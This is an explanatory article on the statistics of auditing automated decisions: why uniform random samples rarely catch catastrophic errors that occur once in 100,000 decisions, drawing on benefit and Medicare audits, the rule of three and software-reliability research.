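# Why uniform random audit samples miss rare catastrophic automated errors

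## How random audits of automated decisions work

In a random audit, reviewers check a small, randomly chosen sample of the decisions an organisation has already made. They work out which ones were wrong and use the result to estimate how often the whole system errs. Auditors checked invoices and tax returns this way long before computers made decisions about people, and the same method is now used on automated systems that award benefits, pay medical bills or approve credit. In the simplest form, the uniform random sample, every decision has the same chance of being selected.

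Auditors sample automated decisions because there are too many to check individually. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, processes over a billion fee-for-service claims a year, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it. At ten minutes a claim, reading them all would occupy more than 80,000 people full time. CMS instead reviews about 37,500 claims in a typical year. In *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, it projected from its fiscal year 2025 sample that 6.55% of the programme's payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection inside EU institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when a system decides welfare claims or sorts patients in large numbers, it is often impractical for a person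 to check every decision as it happens.

Britain's benefit system works on a similar scale. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays around 24.3 million people, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Its reviewers examined 13,043 claims for that edition, about 0.05% of the claims in payment for the benefits they covered, according to the accompanying *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The department used those reviews, along with older results and assumptions for the smaller benefits, to estimate that it had overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its spending.

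Both audits include decisions that were not automated, and neither uses a strictly uniform sample. CMS splits its claims into groups and samples at random within each, a method called stratified sampling. DWP samples each benefit separately, so it reviews a larger share of Housing Benefit claims (0.16%) than of State Pension claims (0.01%). The reasoning behind both audits is easiest to see in the uniform case.

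### From a list of decisions to an error rate

The procedure has changed little since the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, described it for its staff in *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992).

A random audit begins with a list of every decision in the period under review. A decision missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for instance, samples from claims in payment, so its list leaves out people it wrongly refused. The department tested the effect of this omission and concluded that it made little or no difference to its estimate of underpayments. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) lists denied claims as well as paid ones. For an automated system, the list is usually easy to produce because the software keeps a log, but a log that holds only approvals also leaves out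 wrongful refusals.

The auditors next draw a random sample from the list, typically by having a computer generate random numbers and pull the matching lines. This differs from haphazard selection, which GAO illustrates with an inspector who checks the poison gas shells stored closest to the bunker entrance. A random draw keeps the reviewer's hunches out of the selection and stops the staff under audit from guessing which files the auditors will open and tidying those.

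The reviewers then decide whether each selected decision was right. To do this, they need a written standard and enough evidence to apply it. DWP first checks its own records for official errors, then asks the claimant for proof of their circumstances. For means-tested benefits, this includes statements from all their bank accounts.

Auditors then calculate the error rate, which is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number reviewed. Every error counts the same, whether someone lost ten pounds or a home. Auditors can also measure errors by the money involved. DWP found that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid, but that the overpayments came to 8.5% of the money. A severity-weighted error rate weights each error by the harm it did. Most of the standard theory, though, concerns the unweighted count.

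The last step is to work out how far the sample's error rate might be from the true one. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 decisions and find 20 errors. The estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

where p is the estimated rate and n the number of reviews. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for 95% confidence, about 0.0087, or 0.9 percentage points. The auditors can report an error rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 2.9%.

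The 95% means that if the auditors repeated the audit many times, with a fresh 1,000 decisions each time, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The interval would change from audit to audit while the true rate stayed the same. Nobody can tell from a single audit whether its interval contains the true rate.

The size of the stream hardly affects the margin of error. GAO corrects for sampling from a finite list by multiplying the margin by √((N − n)/N), where N is the number of decisions on the list and n is the number reviewed. With 1,000 reviews out of 100,000 decisions the factor is 0.995, and with 1,000 out of 10 million it is 0.99995. The margin is 0.86 percentage points in the smaller stream and 0.87 in the larger. The uncertainty comes from how many errors land among the 1,000, which depends on the share of decisions that are wrong and hardly at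 all on how many decisions go unreviewed. An agency whose caseload grows a hundredfold can therefore keep the same audit team and nearly the same precision.

A more precise estimate costs more because it needs a larger sample. In an example from GAO's guide, auditors check 100 of the 12,000 requisitions a supply depot received in a year and find that the depot could not fill 36 of them. They can then estimate that it could not fill 36% of the year's requisitions, plus or minus about 10 points. Checking 400 requisitions reduces the margin to 4.8 points, so four times the work roughly halves it. Separate estimates for parts of a system also add to the cost, because each part needs its own sample. The inspector general's office that measured Medicare's error rate from 1996 to 2002 sampled about 6,000 claims a year. According to CMS, that was enough to estimate a national rate but not rates by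 contractor or type of service.

The plus-or-minus formula also relies on the sample containing a fair number of errors. If the sample contains none, the formula gives an absurd 0% plus or minus 0, so auditors use a different bound called the rule of three.

### Estimating, discovering and stopping errors

An organisation may want an audit to estimate its error rate, to discover that some kind of error exists, or to stop individual errors before they do harm. A uniform random sample is well suited only to estimating the rate, because these purposes place different demands on a sample.

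Auditors can estimate how many errors there are even though reviewers never see most of them. If 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled decisions are wrong, the auditors can estimate that about 2% of all decisions are wrong, without knowing which of the unreviewed ones those are.

Discovery is different because the sample must contain at least one instance of the error. One instance shows that the problem exists, but if reviewers find none, they learn only that it is probably not common. GAO treats discovery sampling as a separate technique, used mainly for fraud. The auditor first sets an intolerable rate and the desired chance of finding at least one case if fraud is that common. For 500 records, a 1% limit and a 95% chance require a sample of 225, and the required sample grows steeply as the limit falls. Reviewers can stop at the first case they find. They learn whether fraud probably exceeds the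 limit, but usually get no estimate of the rate.

Random audits are poorly suited to stopping an error, because that requires reaching the particular decision before it takes effect. The EDPS points out that reviewers sample decisions after the organisation has implemented them, when the harm may already have happened, and that errors in the cases they did not select can go unnoticed. GAO also describes a partial exception from manufacturing called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector holds back a whole batch, tests a random part of it and releases the batch only if that part is good enough. An agency could in principle hold a day's decisions in the same way. But the method accepts or rejects whole batches, so a batch that passes can still contain errors. In GAO's example, the inspector checks 180 of 2,500 typed-up questionnaires and passes the batch if no more than 6 of those 180 are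 bad. A batch with about 44 bad records would pass roughly 95% of the time.

GAO warns auditors that no single sample can be the best possible on all four qualities of a good audit sample: representative (it gives an accurate estimate), corrective (it turns up as many errors as possible so that someone can fix them), protective (it covers the items of highest value) and preventive (nobody can predict what it will include). If 5% of an inventory's records are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about 5 bad ones. An auditor who knows which records are prone to error can find far more by checking those, but must also sample the remaining records and weight the results to draw conclusions about the whole inventory.

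DWP separates measurement from investigation and correction. It uses random reviews to measure the system, but investigates particular people for fraud based on referrals, risk indicators and intelligence, and it warns against comparing the two sets of figures. Another programme finds and corrects wrong Universal Credit claims. According to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, this programme had around 6,000 staff by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, with estimated savings of £581 million. It had reviewed nearly ninety times as many claims as the 2026 measurement sample contains, which is a fair indication of how much more work it takes to correct errors than to count them.

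### An agency that makes 10 million decisions a year

Suppose an agency makes 10 million automated decisions a year. One decision in 100 contains an ordinary error, meaning one that does little harm and that the agency can correct, such as a payment that is £20 short until the following month. One decision in 100,000 contains a catastrophic error, meaning one that does very large or irreversible harm, such as a death or the prosecution of an innocent person. The agency therefore makes 100,000 ordinary errors and 100 catastrophic ones each year.

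Whether an error is catastrophic depends on the harm it causes, not its frequency. When catastrophic errors are common, a random sample finds them as readily as other common errors. This agency faces the harder case, in which catastrophic errors are rare and a random sample can easily miss them.

If the agency reviews 1,000 decisions a year, drawn uniformly at random, the sample will contain 10 ordinary errors on average, and the agency will report an error rate of about 1%, plus or minus 0.6 points. That estimate is sound, but the audit is close to useless for repairing mistakes because it finds only about 10 of the 100,000 ordinary errors. The reported rate also carries almost no information about the catastrophic errors. If they doubled to 200 a year, the combined rate of ordinary and catastrophic errors would rise from 1.001% to 1.002%, a change about 600 times smaller than the margin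 of error.

A further assumption is that reviewers recognise every error they see, although real reviewers do not. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most research finds people unable to do reliably what such policies ask of them. That evidence is about people who judge an algorithm's output as it appears. Auditors who reopen a case later, with more time and more documents, may well do better, but they can also be swayed if they see the system's answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

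The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases are sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers overlook one error in five, a true error rate of 2% will appear as 1.6%, and the interval will be slightly narrower than if they had caught every error. For this reason, DWP has a team of expert checkers reassess a selection of finished reviews.

Assuming that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they read makes a random sample look more effective than it would be in practice. If the sample still misses the agency's catastrophic errors under this assumption, the cause is that it did not include the decisions containing them, and better reviewer training would not help.

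## The sample size needed to find an error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions

The agency in the example makes one catastrophic error in every 100,000 decisions. If its reviewers recognise every error they read, the chance that an audit finds one of these catastrophic errors depends only on the error rate and the sample size.

A decision picked at random has a chance p of containing a catastrophic error, here 1/100,000, and a chance 1 − p of being free of one. The chance that two picks are both free of one is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n picks it is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the sample contains at least one catastrophic error, is therefore

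1 − (1 − p)^n.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for programs that control things like aircraft. There, n is the number of inputs a program receives and p is its chance of failing on each one.

| Decisions reviewed | Catastrophic errors in the sample, on average | Detection probability | Reviewer hours at ten minutes each |
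|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 170 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 17,000 |
| 299,572 | 3.0 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 460,515 | 4.6 | 99% | 77,000 |

To be 95% sure of finding at least one error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the agency has to review a random sample of about 300,000 decisions. A sample of 100,000 contains one such error on average, but some samples of that size contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

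Reviewing the roughly 300,000 decisions needed for a 95% chance of finding such an error would take about 50,000 hours at 10 minutes each, or 25 people working full time for a year. A uniform sample as large as Medicare's annual review, 37,500 claims, would have a 31% chance of containing an error this rare, and one as large as the British benefit sample, 13,043 claims, would have a 12% chance. If reviewers recognise only four in five catastrophic errors, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one grows to about 374,000 decisions.

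Finding the first catastrophic error takes an average of 1/p reviews, or 100,000, so at 1,000 reviews a year the agency would wait a century on average. If it reviewed 1,000 decisions a month instead, the average wait would fall to 100 months, a little over eight years. Half of such audits would find their first catastrophic error within 69 months, but one in twenty would still have found nothing after 25 years. In 100 months the agency makes about 83 million decisions, including about 833 catastrophic errors, and its reviewers would read an average of one of those errors.

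### What a sample with no errors establishes

Most of the agency's audits will therefore find no catastrophic errors. Even if the agency reads 1,000 decisions a month, it has an 89% chance of going a year without finding one. Its auditors then have to decide what they can conclude from finding none.

The usual method is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. The highest rate that passes this test satisfies

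(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n reviewed cases show no error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level; the limit is 4.6/n at 99% and 2.3/n at 90%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many documents match a criterion by classifying a sample of them, uses the 90% version.

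The rule became widely known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues at the University of Cologne applied it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when other surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. They collected well-known series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder removals with no reported major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged across the series from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which by the rule of three correspond to about 750 patients and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend keyhole surgery as the method of choice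 on the basis of single studies like these.

For the agency, 1,000 clean reviews give an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of catastrophic errors, or 30,000 a year across 10 million decisions. The true number is 100. The auditors can rule out a total above 30,000, but they cannot distinguish a system that makes no catastrophic errors from one that makes 100 a year. A sample of 1,000 is certain to be clean if the agency makes no catastrophic errors, 99% likely to be clean if it makes 100 a year and 90% likely if it makes 1,000. Someone who thought "none" and "100 a year" equally likely before the audit should afterwards put the chance of "none" at 50.25%.

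The same 1,000 clean reviews would be strong evidence against a more common error. If the true rate were 1 in 200, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors only 0.67% of the time, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026).

Managers often want a best guess rather than a worst-case upper limit. The raw error rate can't provide one, because it is zero for any system with no errors in the sample. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), where n is the sample size. This approximates the estimate that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. After 1,000 clean reviews it gives 40 in 100,000, forty times the agency's true rate. Any other system with 1,000 clean reviews would get the same figure, because with no errors to count, the estimate depends only on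 the sample size.

The rule of three covers only one kind of error at a time. An agency may want to use the same sample to rule out wrongful prosecutions, wrongful evictions and other serious errors, and each kind it adds is another chance for an upper limit to be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple correction, which sets the limit for M kinds of error at ln(M/0.05)/n. For 20 kinds the limit is about 6/n, so the agency needs twice as many reviews without an error to make the same claim about all 20 at once. Counting only the kinds that did not appear in the sample would make the limit too low, because the agency would be choosing them after seeing the data.

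### Estimating and comparing rates this low

Reviewers who find one catastrophic error still can't estimate precisely how often the agency makes them. If they read 100,000 decisions and find one such error, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, a more than 200-fold range.

To estimate the error rate with any precision, the auditors must find many errors. When a sample contains x rare errors, the standard error of that count is about √x, so the 95% margin of error as a share of the count is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At one error per 100,000 decisions, the auditors would have to review about 9.6 million of the 10 million decisions the agency makes in a year, which would take 1.6 million hours.

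Comparisons are costly too. Suppose the agency replaces its software and wants to know whether the rate has risen from 1 to 2 in 100,000. It would like an 80% chance of noticing such a doubling (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. The standard formula for the number of reviews per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²,

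where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.00002, it gives about 2.35 million reviews of each version. At 1,000 reviews a month, one version would take 196 years. To notice ordinary errors rising from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 reviews of each version would do.

Small samples with no errors can make such comparisons look easier than they are. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital with an estimated two incidents in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then requires a radiology consultant to check each tube's position on an X-ray, and sees no complications in the next 125 insertions. By the rule of three, the new risk could be as high as 2.4%, so the result does not show an improvement. Quigley and colleagues' own formula puts the risk at 0.32%, which they read as suggesting that it has fallen. But if the check had made no difference,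 there would still have been a 61% chance of no incidents in 125 insertions.

### Streams of limited size

The detection formula assumes an unlimited number of decisions. In a finite list, reviewers do not read the same decision twice, so each error-free decision they read makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to contain an error. If the list contains K errors and reviewers read a fraction f of it, they miss all K with a probability of about (1 − f)^K.

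If a million decisions contain 10 errors, a uniform random sample containing a fraction f of the decisions misses all 10 with a probability of about (1 − f)^10. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that probability must be 0.05, which makes f about 26%. Reviewers would therefore have to read about 259,000 decisions.

| Decisions on the list | Catastrophic errors among them | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the list |
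|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 95,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 10 | 259,000 | 26% |
| 10 million | 100 | 295,000 | 3% |
| Endless | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | – |

Smaller agencies need fewer reviews, but the reduction is not proportional to their size. An agency with a tenth of the decisions needs almost as many reviews, and one with a hundredth has to review nearly all of its decisions. The rule of three slightly overstates the sample needed for a finite list, as *SignalCount* points out, because a sample with no errors is a little less likely there than in an endless stream. Correcting for a finite list matters more for estimation. If the larger agency only wants to know how many catastrophic errors it made this year, to within 20%, it needs about 4.9 million reviews instead of 9.6 million.

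A sample just large enough to find one error will usually miss most of the others. On average, a uniform sample contains the same share of the errors as it does of the decisions. Reviewers who read 26% of a million decisions will find 2.6 of the 10 errors on average, and the audit will not help the people harmed by the other seven or so. For a 95% chance of catching all 10, the reviewers would have to read 99.5% of the decisions. The larger agency could spend 50,000 hours on its audit and find about 3 of its 100 catastrophic errors.

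### Shared causes, bunched errors and software updates

The errors discussed so far had separate causes. Software errors tend to recur, though, and a single fault might produce all 100 of the agency's catastrophic errors, say by mishandling every claimant who has two records under different names. The chance that a uniform sample contains at least one of them stays the same, because each of the 100 decisions is as likely to be picked as before. But finding one is far more useful, because engineers can trace the fault and search the log for the other 99.

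If the 100 errors come from 20 separate faults, with five errors each, finding one error leads engineers to only the five caused by the same fault. For a 95% chance of finding a particular fault, reviewers would have to read 45% of the year's decisions, or 4.5 million. The total error rate is the same in both cases, so the required sample size depends heavily on the number of faults, which the auditors do not know in advance.

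Testing takes longer when a system can fail in many different ways. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures from about 5,000 recorded sessions, in which AI agents wrote code for real users, into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a kind of failure not yet seen. If no failures had appeared, the rule of three would have allowed the same claim after 30 sessions, but new kinds kept appearing.

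An ordinary 95% limit holds for a sample size fixed in advance. If testers recalculate it after every batch and stop at the first reassuring result, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore built a limit that stays valid whenever the testers choose to stop.

Errors can also bunch in time. Suppose all 100 catastrophic errors fall in one week, after a faulty data transfer. If the agency draws its 12,000 reviews at random from the whole year, it has an 11% chance of including at least one, the same as if the errors were spread evenly. Taking all 12,000 from one randomly chosen week may be easier, but it lowers that chance to about 2%. The agency would almost certainly find an error if it picked the bad week, but it has only a 1 in 52 chance of picking it. The average number of errors found is 0.12 under either method.

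Engineers who test software by running it continuously do not have this protection, because they see its outputs in sequence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather, and a failure can corrupt a program's memory so that the next run fails as well. If tests pass or fail together in blocks of ten, 300,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is ten times higher. Salako and Zhao also found situations in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because an isolated failure is some evidence that failures do not come in long runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian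 Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even slight departures from independence can matter a good deal.

Software updates are the most damaging of these complications for an audit that builds up its sample over years, because reviews of one version measure only that version's error rate. Li and colleagues note that past draws provide no information about future ones if the failure rate can change arbitrarily between draws. An agency that reviews 1,000 decisions a month and updates its software every quarter gets 3,000 reviews per version, which gives it a 3% chance of finding a catastrophic error before the next update. If it finds none, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, or up to 10,000 catastrophic errors a year.

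Most updates change only part of a system, so throwing away all the earlier evidence may be too strict. Salako and Zhao describe methods that let an assessor carry over part of the old system's record if there are good grounds for thinking the new one is no worse. Such grounds are hard to find, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault might do.

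### Using prior knowledge to shrink the sample

All these sample sizes are calculated as if the auditors knew nothing about the error rate before they began. Bayesian statisticians object that this is rarely true. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the error rate before seeing the data, and update it with each result.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists know that an established contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one, which seems too pessimistic for a similar product.

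Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. They expressed it as a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act roughly as counts of past patients with and without a reaction. The values that fit were a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, so the prior counted about as much as data from 28 patients. Adding the 167 new patients without a reaction to b lowers the average risk to 0.042/195, or 0.022%, and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

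But the answer depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that priors statisticians commonly use to express ignorance can put the upper limit for the same 167 patients anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%. The choice of prior usually matters little because the data soon outweigh it, but a sample with no events can do little to correct a bad prior. They conclude that analysts should think hard about the prior and state it openly.

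They also warn that the upper limit is not always the cautious choice, because overestimating a test's false positive rate can make a disease look less likely. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To estimate the chance that she had the disorder, the family needed the test's false positive rate. The high rate given by the rule of three put that chance at under 2%. The average rate from a prior based on expert advice put it at about 5%.

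The agency could use prior knowledge in the same way. For one simple family of priors, with a = 1, the upper limit after n clean reviews is about 3/(n + b), so b acts like a number of clean reviews completed before the audit starts. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000 with only 10,000 reviews, the auditors need b to be 290,000. They can justify the smaller sample if they have that much evidence from an earlier version or a similar agency, but about 97% of the evidence for the system's safety would then be older evidence that they assume still applies.

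### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also used Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, but were much less hopeful about what prior knowledge can do. They considered a safety-critical program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). By the same reasoning, an agency that has reviewed 1,000 decisions and found no catastrophic error has an even chance that its next 1,000 decisions contain none, and about a 1% chance that its next 100,000 contain none.

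In their example, an observer who saw a program run for 1,000 hours without failing could conclude that it had an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had started with a 46% belief that it would. The test added only four percentage points to the observer's confidence.

Engineers could use a strong prior if they could justify it, but Littlewood and Strigini found the usual justifications weak. A developer's good record helps only a little. After ten successes in ten projects, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next project fails is still 1 in 12. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system they examined, increasing the total running time almost twelvefold made the average time between failures less than four times longer. In some large systems, about a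 third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They judged that combining several kinds of evidence also helps, but not dramatically.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating test times. They used a typical requirement for aircraft systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Either test would produce only one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

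Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, which are easier to measure, but this works only if the failures are unrelated. In that case, two separately written programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together only once in a million. The agency might likewise calculate that if its software makes a catastrophic error in 1 decision in 1,000 and a human checker misses 1 in 100 of those, 1 in 100,000 gets through. But the cases that confuse software may also confuse people, and if the checker misses one in five of these errors, the true rate is 1 in 5,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. To learn how often two safeguards fail together, testers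 have to observe the joint failures directly, which requires the large sample they were trying to avoid.

These arguments were about failure rates thousands of times lower than the agency's, and they do not make a rate of 1 in 100,000 impossible to demonstrate. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone is prepared to pay for. The agency would need about 300,000 clean reviews for each version of its software, which is expensive but possible. Britain's programme to correct Universal Credit claims has already reviewed nearly four times as many.

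Automation may reduce the number of checks people must do. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method in which an AI model judged every session and people checked only some of its verdicts. The number of human checks fell from 3,045 to 896, although the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Littlewood and Strigini had seen a similar change in software testing, where faster computers made very long simulated tests practical. They noted that the main doubt then becomes whether the automated judge of right and wrong answers is reliable. The agency would find that doubt hard to remove. An automated reviewer could read all 10 million decisions, but if it misses the same kinds of error as the system, it will pass the 100 catastrophic ones. People would have to read about 300,000 of the decisions it passed, and find no catastrophic errors, to show by random checks alone that fewer than 1 in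 100,000 of them contain one.

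## Why average harm is harder to estimate than the error rate

The plain error rate counts every error equally, so the agency's 100 catastrophic errors a year barely affect it. Weighting each error by the harm it does corrects this and gives the severity-weighted error rate, which is the average harm per decision. But a random sample that measures the plain error rate well can be almost useless for measuring average harm.

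To calculate it, auditors give each decision a harm score, h, which is zero if the decision was right. Across N decisions, the severity-weighted error rate is

H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N.

When errors fall into a few kinds, this is the same as

H = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …,

where p₁ is the share of decisions containing the first kind of error, w₁ is the weight of that error, and so on. Auditors who review n decisions at random estimate H by averaging the scores in their sample. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

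(p₁w₁² + p₂w₂² + … − H²)/n.

The variance depends on the squares of the weights. If two kinds of error are equally common and one has ten times the weight of the other, it adds ten times as much to the average harm but a hundred times as much to the sum of squares.

### Average harm in a sample of 1,000 decisions

Let an ordinary error count for 100 units of harm and a catastrophic one for 1,000,000. The agency's true average harm per decision is then

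H = 0.01 × 100 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 1 + 10 = 11.

Only one in a thousand of the agency's errors is catastrophic, but these errors account for 10 of the 11 units of harm and 99.999% of the variance.

About 99% of samples of 1,000 decisions contain no catastrophic error. A typical one contains 10 ordinary errors, which add up to 1,000 units of harm, so the auditors estimate the average harm at about 1 unit per decision. Nearly all the remaining samples contain exactly one catastrophic error, which adds 1,000,000 units and raises the estimate to about 1,001. A sample of this size essentially never gives an estimate near the true average of 11.

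This estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average across all possible samples equals the true average harm, (99 × 1 + 1 × 1,001)/100 = 11. But the agency draws only one sample a year, so it would typically report a figure near 1 for decades, then one near 1,001, then one near 1 again. Its managers could easily mistake this for a disaster followed by a quick recovery, although the system had not changed.

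To estimate average harm to within 20%, the auditors need a margin of error of 2.2. The standard deviation of harm per decision is about 3,162, so

1.96 × 3,162/√n = 2.2,

which gives an n of about 7.9 million independent draws. About 9,500 reviews would measure the plain error rate to within 20%. To measure only this year's average harm, the auditors need 4.4 million reviews, after the correction for a finite list.

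Analysts often trim the most extreme values to make an average more stable. Here, trimming would produce an estimate of about 1 every time, which is one-eleventh of the true average. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb objects to trimming because it distorts the expected loss and discards information.

### Intervals that are too narrow and bounds that are too wide

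The usual formula for a confidence interval estimates the spread of harm from the sample itself, so it understates the uncertainty when the sample contains no catastrophic error. A typical sample has 10 ordinary errors and no catastrophic one, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 and a standard error of about 0.3. The auditors would report average harm of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.6, when the true value is 11.

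In the 1% of samples that contain a catastrophic error, the interval runs from about −960 to 2,960. It includes the true value, but also negative values, which would absurdly mean that the agency's mistakes do good. The 95% interval therefore contains the true value in only about 1% of audits. With 100,000 reviews, that figure rises only to about 63%, the probability that a sample of that size contains a catastrophic error.

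Accountants faced the same difficulty decades ago. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Research Council, describes ledgers in which nearly every entry is correct and a few are badly wrong. One study it cites covered 55 sets of customer accounts, chosen because they contained many errors. Even so, the median error rate was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 entries would contain about two errors. The report concludes that the usual confidence interval is unreliable for such data, and simulations with real audit records support this conclusion.

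A bound that holds whatever the sample has missed is easy to construct. The auditors take the upper limit on the rate of catastrophic errors and assume that each one does the greatest possible harm. With 1,000 reviews and no catastrophic error, this gives

3/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 3,000 units per decision.

That is about 270 times the true average. The simplest accounting bound is looser still, because it uses the upper limit on the rate of errors of all sizes and treats every error as the largest possible. With ten errors in 1,000 reviews, that limit is about 1.7% and the bound is 17,000. The National Research Council report calls such bounds "overly conservative".

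A manager can do little with an estimate that average harm is between 1 and 3,000 units. The upper bound also depends on the assumed worst case. If the reviewers learn that an error could do 10 million units of harm, the bound rises to 30,000, even though they have read no more files.

### Harm with no typical size

The example allows only two sizes of harm, but real errors cover a wide range. When a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total, statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an error does more than x units of harm is

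(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible harm and α is the tail index. The lower the tail index, the heavier the tail.

With a tail index of 1.1, errors become about 2.1 times rarer each time the harm doubles. Errors that do between 200 and 400 units of harm are therefore less than half as common as those that do between 100 and 200, but each does twice as much harm on average, so as a group they do 93% as much. The same ratio holds for the next group, from 400 to 800, and for each one after it, so the total builds up slowly over a very long range. With a tail index of 3, each group does only a quarter as much harm as the previous one, so the most extreme errors add little to the total.

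At a tail index of 1 or below, the groups do not shrink and the mean is infinite. Any finite sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to keep growing as more data come in and never settles. At an index of 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error does not estimate any fixed value.

When the tail index α is above 1, the worst fraction q of errors causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. The worst 1% of errors cause 10% of the harm if α is 2, 22% if it is 1.5, and 66% if it is 1.1. At 1.1, the worst one in 100,000 errors causes 35% of the harm.

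A Pareto distribution of harm could easily produce the agency's average of 11 units per decision. If each error does at least m = 100 units of harm and the tail index α is 1.1, the mean is mα/(α − 1), or 1,100 units per error. One decision in 100 contains an error, so the average is 11 units per decision. But auditors who average the harm from 1,000 errors will get less than 1,100 about 91% of the time, and their median result will be about 600. Even with a million errors, as many as the agency makes in ten years, the median result is about 840.

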